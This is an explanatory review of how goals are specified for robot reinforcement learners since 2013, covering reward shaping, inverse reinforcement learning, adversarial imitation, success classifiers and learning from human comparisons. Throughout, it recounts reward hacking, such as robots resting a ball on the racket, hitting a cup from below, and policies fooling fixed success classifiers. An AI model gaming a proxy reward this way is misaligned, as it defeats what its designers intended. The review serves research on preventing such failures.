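# Reward specification in robot reinforcement learning since 2013: demonstrations, preference learning and reward hacking

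## What the 2013 survey said about giving a robot its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm changes the machine's behaviour to increase the total reward. Roboticists use it for movements that are hard to program directly, such as walking, grasping or hitting a ball. The engineer doesn't have to describe the movement but must write the rule that scores it, a task called reward specification. This is harder than it looks because a trained robot does whatever scores well, which can differ from what its designer wanted.

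Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, called the difficulty of giving a robot its goal the "curse of goal specification". Their survey lists it with three other curses, which are high-dimensional problems, expensive real-world trials and inaccurate simulators. Since then, researchers have inferred rewards from demonstrations, fitted them to human judgments, had language models write them, and in many cases replaced them with imitation. These approaches respond to problems already visible in 2013 in simple experiments with a robot arm and a children's toy.

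### States, actions and rewards

Kober and colleagues introduce the basic terms with the example of a robot that learns to return a table tennis ball. The state is everything about the present that is needed to predict what comes next, which here includes the position and velocity of the ball and of the robot's joints. An action is what the robot does at one time step, such as the torques it sends to its motors. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. In table tennis, that number could depend on whether the stroke succeeded and how much energy it used.

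Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return J, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, averaged over everything that chance may do:

J = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_H]

H is the last time step of the attempt, which the literature calls an episode or a rollout. For tasks without a fixed end, designers often multiply each later reward by a further power of a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

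J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Someone has to tune γ by hand, and a low value makes the policy short-sighted. Kober and colleagues warn that even the optimal controller for a low γ can be unstable, so choosing γ is part of stating the goal.

A reinforcement learner gets only a score for what it did, unlike a supervised learner, which gets correct answers, or an imitation learner, which gets demonstrations. It must therefore explore to find out whether something else would have scored better. On a physical robot, this exploration takes time, wears out hardware and usually needs a person standing by to reset the scene.

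### The curse of goal specification

A robot can learn from its attempts only if they earn different total rewards. Otherwise, it can't tell a better policy from a worse one. This is a problem with the reward that seems most natural, which the robot gets only when it achieves the task. Roboticists call this a sparse reward. A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match might never win one before it wears out, and so would never learn anything.

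The size of the search makes this worse. Kober and colleagues describe a second task, ball paddling, in which a robot arm keeps bouncing a ball that is tied to its racket by an elastic string. The state has 20 dimensions: an angle and a velocity for each of seven joints, plus three coordinates and three velocities for the ball. Dividing each dimension into just ten levels gives 10²⁰ states, too many for a robot to find a skilled performance by moving at random.

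The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the robot towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. This produces a dense reward, which also scores the steps along the way. Shaping gives the learner a measure of how close it is to the goal, and Kober and colleagues report that robot learning has repeatedly benefited from it. They also call it a substantial manual contribution, since whoever writes the intermediate rewards has to know a good deal about the task.

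Designers also want things besides success at the task. Hitting a table tennis ball very hard may score well, but it is likely to damage the robot or shorten its life. Rapid changes in the motor commands may excite unmodelled vibrations, so designers often subtract a penalty for such changes from the reward. Every such term needs a weight, and the weights determine how much of one aim the robot should give up for another, even though the designer may never have compared the two.

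A pendulum task in Kober and Peters (2011) shows how a reward function trades one aim against another. A robot joint had to swing a heavy pendulum upright and hold it there with as little motor torque as possible. The reward at each step was −c₁q² + c₂ log cos(c₃u/u_max), where q is the angle from upright, u is the torque, and the constants are about 0.507, 0.405 and 1.571. With these constants, a pendulum hanging straight down lowers the reward by 5 per step. Using half the maximum torque lowers it by about 0.14, the same as leaning roughly 30 degrees off upright. Whoever writes the reward has to decide how much torque is worth how much angle, and Kober and Peters note that other constants would give a different trade-off.

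The last part of the curse matters most for what came later. Kober and colleagues write that reinforcement learning algorithms are "notorious for exploiting the reward function" in ways the designer did not anticipate. Their example is again ball paddling. If part of the reward measures how close the ball comes to a desired highest point, many solutions would simply lift the racket with the ball resting on it, which scores well without any paddling. They do not report a particular run in which this happened. They also call these solutions locally optimal, meaning that small changes to the movement lower the score, although a quite different movement, real paddling, might raise it.

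Here the distance to the desired height is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises rather than what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. Resting the ball on the racket is a clear example, though the survey does not use the term and formal definitions came years later.

### Three rewards for catching a ball in a cup

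In the survey's longest worked example, a designer runs into this problem and fixes it. In ball-in-a-cup, a small ball hangs on a 40 cm string from the bottom of a cup, and the player has to swing or jerk the ball into the air and catch it in the cup. Kober and Peters attached the cup to the end of a seven-jointed robot arm.

The obvious reward is binary, one if the ball ends up in the cup and zero if not. This matches the goal exactly, but gives a near miss the same score as an attempt where the ball never moved. To give credit for getting closer, Kober and Peters first scored each attempt by the smallest distance between ball and cup. According to the survey, the algorithm exploited this by hitting the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and brings the two almost as close together.

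The original paper is more cautious about this episode, saying only that the algorithm "could otherwise learn" to hit the bottom of the cup, for a reward very close to the best possible. It does report that the same failure occurred in a related task called casting, in which the arm had to place a ball on a string into a cup standing in front of it. When the score was a single distance, learning raised the return, but the arm often ended up doing something like hitting the cup from the side. Kober and Peters replaced that distance with the sum of three, measured from the ball to the top, centre and bottom of the cup.

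For ball-in-a-cup the repair was to build in the knowledge that a ball can enter a cup only from above. Let t_c be the moment when the ball passes the level of the rim on its way down. The reward at that moment is

r(t_c) = exp(−α(x_c − x_b)² − α(y_c − y_b)²)

and at every other moment it is zero. The x and y values are the horizontal positions of cup and ball, and α is 100. A ball that drops through the centre of the cup earns 1. If the positions are in metres, a miss by 5 cm earns 0.78, a miss by 10 cm earns 0.37 and a miss by 20 cm almost nothing. A ball that strikes the cup from underneath without first rising above the rim earns zero, so the shortcut has lost its value.

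The new formula gives zero to every attempt in which the ball stays below the rim, so a robot starting from scratch would again have no differences in reward to learn from. Kober and Peters therefore started from a demonstration. A person moved the arm through the game by hand while the robot recorded its joint movements. The robot's copy missed the cup by several centimetres, but it brought the ball above the rim, and from there the reward could guide the search. In five runs of about an hour each, the robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts, caught the ball regularly after 70 to 80, and reached its best performance by 100.

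People stayed involved throughout. They had to untangle the string and reset the ball. A reward formula for a physical robot depends on accurate measurements, and the cameras sometimes lost track of the ball, so people also had to correct the reward by hand.

Policies that caught the ball in simulation usually missed by several centimetres on the real arm, and vice versa. More generally, Kober and colleagues describe learning algorithms that exploit a simulator's errors whenever those errors raise the simulated reward. A robot can then learn something useless even if its reward function is right, because the simulated physics is wrong.

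### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Researchers had known since the 1990s that one class of shaping rewards could guide a learner without creating shortcuts, a result that came out of a failure with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a learner to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled near the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. A course at Brown University (2024) teaches a similar failure with robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

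Suppose a robot hand starts 10 cm from its target. It earns 1 point for each centimetre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 100 points for staying at the target, which ends the attempt. Going straight to the target earns 110 points. A dozen round trips that stop just short of it earn nearly 120, and the robot can keep making them for as long as the attempt lasts.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward the amount

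F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the robot hand's potential is minus its distance to the target in centimetres, and γ = 1, then moving 10 cm closer adds 10 to the reward and moving back subtracts 10, so the round trip adds zero. The same holds for any loop, because the potentials of the states in between cancel. That leaves the potential of the last state minus that of the first, which is zero because a loop ends in the state where it began.

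Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a version in which every step also has a reward of −1. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, one step forward and one back totals (3 − 1) − 1 = +1, so the agent can earn more by wandering than by reaching the goal. With potentials that rise by 3 per step in the right direction, this detour totals (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2, as two wasted steps would without shaping.

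The proof starts with Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. By the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q* in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies carry over too. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires every attempt to end with certainty in a final state with potential zero. Otherwise a robot could gain reward merely by finishing close to its target.

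*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the problem. The designer can choose any potential, but a good one speeds up learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which would make the shaped problem trivial but isn't known in advance. The 1999 paper instead used rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal in a grid world, and found that they substantially reduced learning time.

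The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping will not change which policy is best under the base reward R. It assumes that R is what the designer wants. If R scores the ball's closeness to a desired height, lifting the racket with the ball on it is as good a policy after shaping as before. The theorem also does not help with the weights on torque or wear. Those terms are supposed to change which policy is best, and they should not cancel out when the robot returns to its starting state, since swinging an arm in a circle uses energy. The theorem does not cover the ball-in-a-cup repair either, because Kober and Peters changed the base reward, and they had to rely on their own knowledge of cups to do it well.

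### The hope placed in inverse reinforcement learning

When the reward function R is hard to write by hand, one option is to infer it from expert demonstrations of the task. Kober and colleagues call this method, known as inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control, a promising alternative to specifying the reward manually. It assumes that the demonstrations contain enough information to reconstruct a reward function.

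The reconstruction cannot be exact because potential-based shaping changes the reward from R to R + F without changing the optimal policies. Even a flawless demonstration is therefore compatible with both rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that leave optimal policies unchanged and explains why combining several sources of data can remove some of the ambiguity.

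For many purposes the ambiguity does no harm. The survey cites a condition that Abbeel and Ng set in 2004, which requires the learned policy to earn as much reward as the demonstrated one. They considered rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the slope of the ground or the distance to an obstacle. A policy that accumulates, on average, the same amount of each feature as the expert meets the condition whatever the weights are, so the robot can match the expert even if nobody has found the true weights.

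The survey recommends inverse reinforcement learning on the grounds that the recovered reward need not be the true one, but it "provides guarantees on the resulting performance of learned behaviors". The guarantee does not cover a quantity that no feature records, such as wear on a gearbox. Someone still has to choose the features, and Kober and colleagues concede that this may take much the same insight as designing a reward. Even so, the survey already listed successes in outdoor navigation, manipulation and four-legged walking, and a later probabilistic version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, could cope with suboptimal demonstrators. One of the navigation robots was Crusher, an off-road vehicle whose designer cared about both time and risk, while its long-range planner used only a grid of cells with a cost attached to each. A careful mapping from terrain features to costs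 produced remarkably human-like driving.

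## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and success examples, 2013 to 2019

The inverse reinforcement learning that the 2013 survey recommended usually searched a small family of rewards. A designer chose features f₁ to f_d, and an algorithm looked for weights w₁ to w_d under which the demonstrations scored well:

R(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + … + w_d f_d(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and fᵢ(τ) is the total amount of feature i along it. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists features that earlier projects had used. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 highway driver had indicators for a collision and for driving on the grass, and a 2014 table tennis reward included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. The algorithm could learn how much that distance mattered only because someone had chosen to include it as a feature.

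Between 2016 and 2019, researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks, and some projects replaced demonstrations with pictures of the finished task. These changes saved the designer work but left more room for the learned reward to be wrong.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many policies can meet Abbeel and Ng's condition of matching the expert's average features. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses among them with a probability model. It assumes that the demonstrator picks trajectories at random, with probability

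p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If actions have random outcomes, the formula also includes the probability of each transition. A trajectory that earns one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that earns five points more is about 150 times as likely. The demonstrator therefore usually does well, but the model allows for an occasional clumsy demonstration.

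Learning means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstration is R(τ) − log Z. Raising the weight wᵢ a little changes R(τ) in proportion to fᵢ(τ), and it changes log Z in proportion to the average of fᵢ over the trajectories the model expects. The gradient is the difference:

∂(log-likelihood)/∂wᵢ = (average fᵢ in the demonstrations) − (average fᵢ under the model)

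Suppose people steering a robot spend an average of one second per run close to obstacles, while trajectories drawn from the current model average four. The gradient is −3, so the weight on closeness falls and the model's trajectories start to stay farther from obstacles. Learning stops when the two averages are equal, the same condition as in 2004.

Most of the computation goes into the average under the model. To predict how the demonstrator would behave under the current weights, the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and solve it again each time the weights change. The first applications computed Z exactly, which is practical only when the states are few and discrete and the physics is known.

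### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Demonstrations cannot uniquely determine the reward, however many there are. For example, a reward could give one point at every step, whatever the robot does. If all attempts last equally long, every policy then earns the same total, so standing still is as optimal as the demonstrated behaviour. An algorithm that requires only that the demonstrations be optimal could return this reward. The maximum-entropy model normally rules it out, because a constant reward makes all trajectories equally likely, and people demonstrating a task such as pouring a drink do not move at random.

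The model can't rule out potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why this matters when the robot or its surroundings change. The shaping term depends on where an action leads, but a learned reward that takes the state and action as input can absorb the term as a bonus for the action itself. That bonus may be wrong once the same action leads somewhere else.

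Suppose the demonstrations show a robot reaching its goal by turning left at a junction. A reward for being at the goal and a reward for turning left at the junction both explain the demonstrations, and they have the same best policy as long as turning left leads to the goal. If someone blocks the passage on the left, only the reward for being at the goal will make the robot look for another way round.

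### Neural networks on a real robot arm

Finn and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes the robot's state directly as input and outputs a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A network can represent far more rewards than a short list of features can, so the ambiguity gets worse. They therefore added two training penalties, one for abrupt changes in the cost over time and one for demonstrations in which the cost doesn't fall steadily. The second penalty relies on the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress towards the goal.

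They also avoided solving a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the cost. Their method, guided cost learning, alternates between small steps:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the algorithm stores the trajectories.
2. An update to the network lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the stored trajectories. Each stored trajectory has the weight exp(−c(τ))/q(τ), where c is its current cost and q is the probability that the controller produces it.
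3. An update to the controller lowers its expected cost, with a limit on how much the controller may change at once.

The second step uses the same difference as before, demonstrations minus learner, but estimates the average under the model from the robot's own attempts. As the controller moves towards behaviour that the network rates as good, examples of that behaviour are added to the network's training data and can correct its ratings. Earlier methods drew their comparison trajectories from a fixed distribution, and adding more of these trajectories generally did not help in the simulated tests.

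Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot with two tasks, each with 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. When they wrote a cost for this task by hand, the robot moved fast and roughly, and it cracked a plate during training. With the learned cost it succeeded every time, while an earlier method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, never succeeded. In the second task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, compared with 10% for the earlier method. A simpler cost without a neural network failed completely.

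Finn and colleagues also tested whether the learned cost for pouring worked by itself. When they froze the cost and trained a new controller on it for new cup positions, success dropped to 34%, compared with 84.7% when cost and controller continued to learn together at the new position. For the dish rack, the frozen cost still gave 100% success. They concluded that for complex movements the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, but noted that the method can still learn such a task by keeping the policy and discarding the cost. They also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels and found the problem too underdetermined.

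### Imitation without a reusable reward

If the cost is going to be thrown away, there may be no need to recover it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, made this argument precise with a quantity called the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

A policy π's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a there. Ho and Ermon's "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (2016) proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the cost, yields a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. The cost serves only to make the two occupancy measures match, so an algorithm could match them directly.

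An exact match would be useless in practice, because a few dozen demonstrations cover a tiny part of all state-action pairs and the robot would have to avoid every pair missing from them. The result also explains why hand-chosen features fail when no weighting of them expresses what the expert cares about. A policy can then do as well as the expert on every weighting and still behave differently.

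Ho and Ermon's algorithm, known as GAIL, relaxes the match with a second network, the discriminator D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the objective as

min over π, max over D:  E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy learns to lower log D, which makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrations. The policy update also includes a bonus for randomness.

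GAIL imitates well. When Fu, Luo and Levine gave it 50 demonstrations on simulated benchmarks, it scored 1,359 on the ant, a four-legged walker, compared with 1,538 for the demonstrating policy. But they point out that once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which again amounts to a constant reward. The robot then has no useful reward for learning a different policy when its surroundings change.

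### A reward that survives a change of physics

Fu, Luo and Levine wanted both a good imitator and a reusable reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert. The policy's action probabilities π(a|s) are already known, so only f has to be learned. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). When training is complete, D is again ½ everywhere, which now means exp(f) = π, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities instead of a constant.

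That f is a valid reward, but it is of the "turn left at the junction" kind, since it scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split it into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward itself in g. Because g depends only on the state, it can't reward a particular action, such as turning left. They prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value of each state, each up to a constant. The proof requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that each action have a deterministic outcome, and that the states be linked closely enough through shared predecessors for training to separate g from h.

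They tested the claim in simulation by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a small maze, they moved the wall to block the demonstrated path. Only the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal, because the other learned rewards favoured the old path. In a second test, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged "ant" robot. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −59. The learned reward still encouraged forward movement, but much less effectively than the true reward.

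Because torque is an action, a state-only reward can't penalize the robot for effort, which designers of physical robots usually want to do. On another benchmark, the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, against 1,840 for the version that also used actions. The demonstrations in all these tests came from policies already trained on the true reward, and such policies are more consistent than a person moving a robot arm by hand.

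### Pictures of success, and how a policy fools the classifier

Demonstrating a task takes skill and often special equipment, and it shows the robot how to do the task when the user may care only about the result. A photograph of the finished task is much easier to provide. A success classifier is a network trained on such images to estimate p(success | s), the probability that a camera image s shows the task completed. The robot receives log p(success | s) as its reward. This reward also gives some guidance before the task is complete, because the probability often rises as the scene comes to resemble the goal.

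When a success classifier is trained once and then left fixed, a policy can earn reward by reaching states that the classifier mistakes for success. Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster, and the classifier is trained on images of the mug on the coaster and images of failures recorded while the robot moved at random. No training image shows the gripper hanging over the coaster and hiding it from the camera, so the classifier's output for that view is arbitrary and may be high. A policy that explores tens of thousands of images will find some of these errors and return to them because they earn reward. Since the classifier never changes, they continue to earn it. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) write in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a classifier trained in advance can avoid this problem only with failure examples covering the entire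 state space.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, which gets its failure examples from the policy itself. Like AIRL, VICE alternates between training the policy and training a classifier, but it uses examples of success instead of full demonstrations. Each round, it runs the policy, adds the resulting states to the training set as failures, and trains the classifier to separate them from the success examples. If the policy has found a view that fools the classifier, that view is now labelled a failure and its score drops.

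Fu, Singh and colleagues used three simulated tasks to compare VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. The numbers are average final distances to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward, paid only at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
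| Ant crawling to a goal 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely got closer to its goal. On the ant and pushing tasks, VICE did better than the true sparse reward because its estimated probabilities also guide the robot when it is far from the goal.

The user still has to decide when success should occur. The figures above come from a version in which the goal is success at every time step. In another version, the goal is to succeed at least once. Fu, Singh and colleagues compared the two on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using hand-written success probabilities. The average distance was about the same (0.59 and 0.61), but the block came closer to the target when one success was enough (0.25 against 0.36).

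### Asking a person

VICE was hard to use on a real robot. It needed many success examples, and the 10,000 used for the pushing task would be impractical to arrange by hand. It also discarded old experience, so training could take millions of steps. Singh and colleagues addressed both problems by reusing stored experience and occasionally having a person label a single image as showing the task done or not done.

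Singh and colleagues ask the person about the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last question. They found that a common rule in machine learning, asking about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, worked poorly. Any image that the classifier wrongly rates as a success is one the policy is already steering towards, because the policy seeks images with high ratings. If the person confirms a success, the image is added to the success examples. Otherwise VICE needs no further step, because it already counts everything the robot has seen as a negative. They also trained the classifier on blends of image pairs with correspondingly blended labels, which makes its output change more gradually and so gives the policy a more useful signal to learn from.

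Singh and colleagues trained a seven-jointed Sawyer arm to do three tasks from camera images alone, with 80 example images of success per task. They tested each trained policy ten times.

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
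| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier's zeros are consistent with the policy fooling its classifier, but they don't prove it, since a classifier that gave the policy no useful signal would also lead to zeros. The middle columns are more informative. With questions alone, only about 0.1% of the images that the robot collects are labeled, while with VICE alone, the definition of success has to be learned from 80 pictures. Each method failed completely at a task where the other succeeded 60% of the time, and only the combination worked on all three tasks.

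For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and its target position. The robot moved the gripper straight to the target without draping the cloth over the box. This is a small case of reward hacking on a physical robot, caused by a formula that many engineers would have tried first.

### Where this left reward learning

By 2019 a person could specify a manipulation task to a real robot without choosing features, writing a formula or demonstrating the movement, provided the reward was updated throughout policy training. Guided cost learning, AIRL and VICE all rely on these updates, and the almond-pouring result shows the risk of training a new policy on a reward that no longer changes.

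Transfer remained a weakness. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL, still described learned rewards as generally "heavily entangled with the dynamics of the environment", though it said adversarial methods had had some success in reducing the problem. AIRL's transfer results were all from simulation. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) reviewed their own experience with real robots in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and named reward specification as a major challenge for learning from camera images. They also reported that robots which plan with a learned model exploit inaccuracies in both the reward and the model, which makes their performance inconsistent.

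Every new task also needed its own pictures, questions and classifier. Singh and colleagues considered about 50 questions per task a burden and suggested that a classifier trained on many tasks could need fewer. Later reward models were trained on many tasks at a far larger scale, but they shared a limitation with these classifiers. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that any model that judges success or failure can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. If no example shows the robot putting the wrong book on the shelf, the classifier has no basis for marking that as a failure.

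## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2013 to 2026

Singh and colleagues' yes-or-no questions work well for a task with a clear end state, such as putting a mug on a coaster. They are less useful for carrying a knife past a customer, because many movements get the knife to the other end of the counter and some are much better than others. In preference learning, a person judges which of two attempts is better, and an algorithm fits a reward to the answers.

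People can often judge movements that they could not demonstrate. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) point out that demonstrating with a many-jointed arm means getting the whole arm's configuration right at every moment. They compare the problem to web search, where people can easily rank the results for a query but struggle to name the best page. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argue for learning from comparisons partly because some robots have bodies so unlike a person's that demonstration is barely possible.

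### From a choice to a reward

The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

With R_A = 2 and R_B = 1, this gives 0.73. A lead of three points gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. The result depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a comparison can't show whether both attempts were good or both were bad.

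The maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator leads to the same formula. If the person must choose between A and B, the probability of choosing A is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). The normalizing constant Z, the part of inverse reinforcement learning that takes the most computation, cancels, so fitting a reward to comparisons is ordinary supervised learning.

A neural network assigns a reward to each time step, and R_A is the sum of these rewards over clip A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable. If the network gives a 0.73 probability that the person will pick A, and the person does, the gradient with respect to R_A is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so training raises R_A slightly. If the person picks B, the gradient is −0.73, so training lowers R_A by much more. Each answer covers a whole clip, so the network needs many answers to learn which time steps affected the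 choice.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, notes that the formula treats the person as one particular kind of random chooser, and that an unmodelled bias could lead to a poor reward. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better.

Training repeats three steps:

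1. Query: the robot acts, and a person compares pairs of its attempts.
2. Fit: supervised learning updates the reward model on all the answers so far.
3. Optimise: reinforcement learning updates the policy to increase the predicted reward.

The new policy then supplies the attempts for the next queries.

### Corrections and ratings on early robots

Jain and colleagues worked with a real Baxter robot moving groceries across a checkout. A planner proposed a trajectory, and the user either clicked on a better one in a ranked list or pushed the arm by hand to correct one point. The correction only had to be better than the proposal, not optimal, so each correction was a comparison between two trajectories.

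Their reward was a weighted sum of features, w·φ, like those in early inverse reinforcement learning. After each correction, the algorithm added the difference between the two feature lists to the weights:

w ← w + φ(corrected) − φ(proposed)

If the robot proposed carrying a knife 10 cm from a person and the user moved it out to 50 cm, the weight on that distance would rise by 0.4, the change in metres. Jain and colleagues proved that if corrections recover, on average, a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, the average shortfall from the user's best trajectory after T rounds has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many corrections halve the bound.

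Five users each trained the robot on ten tasks, using about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. For a separate test, an expert rated 1,300 trajectories, and Jain and colleagues measured how well each method's top choice matched those ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner with hand-coded preferences scored 0.57, partly because rules such as not moving heavy items over fragile ones are hard to write down. An algorithm that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory scored 0.45 because it accumulated contradictory examples.

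The low label count depended on features that engineers had prepared. These specified which objects were heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and included 75 further numbers describing the arm's posture and the object's motion. A planner also produced the candidate movements, so the robot did not have to learn how to move. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to a second robot, the PR2.

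In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) argued for ratings over comparisons. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones, but pointed out that a comparison carries only one bit of information. In psychological experiments, people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Ratings can also show how much better one attempt is than another.

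Ratings are noisy, so Daniel and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a predicted reward and the uncertainty of the prediction. The robot requested a rating only when that uncertainty was large compared with the usual noise in the expert's ratings. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot that learned to grasp, and they reused the reward learned for a box to train grasps of a pestle. In the 2014 paper, they also noted that the model can predict rewards correctly only in regions the robot has already visited, a limit that became important later. They therefore chose a learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The follow-up by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, still used ratings.

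### Which pairs to ask about

A person's time is usually the scarcest resource, so researchers tried to choose informative questions. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) generated pairs of simulated car trajectories so that whichever one the person preferred, the answer would rule out many of the remaining candidate reward weights. This is practical when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but much harder when it is a neural network.

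*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, says that a query should ideally maximise the expected gain in information, and describes this as an open research challenge. Christiano and colleagues had used a rough substitute, training three reward networks on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. If the three networks give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, an answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be equally good. The results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than asking about random pairs.

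### Short clips and deep networks

The 2017 experiments needed no hand-made features. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose one, declared a tie or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

All the robots were simulated. On eight standard tasks, including walking and reaching, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although the human results came from a single run per task. Training on 1,400 synthetic comparisons, generated by a program from the true reward, did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward.

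The researchers then trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no standard reward existed. Training took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward function for the same backflip by hand took two hours and gave a less elegant result.

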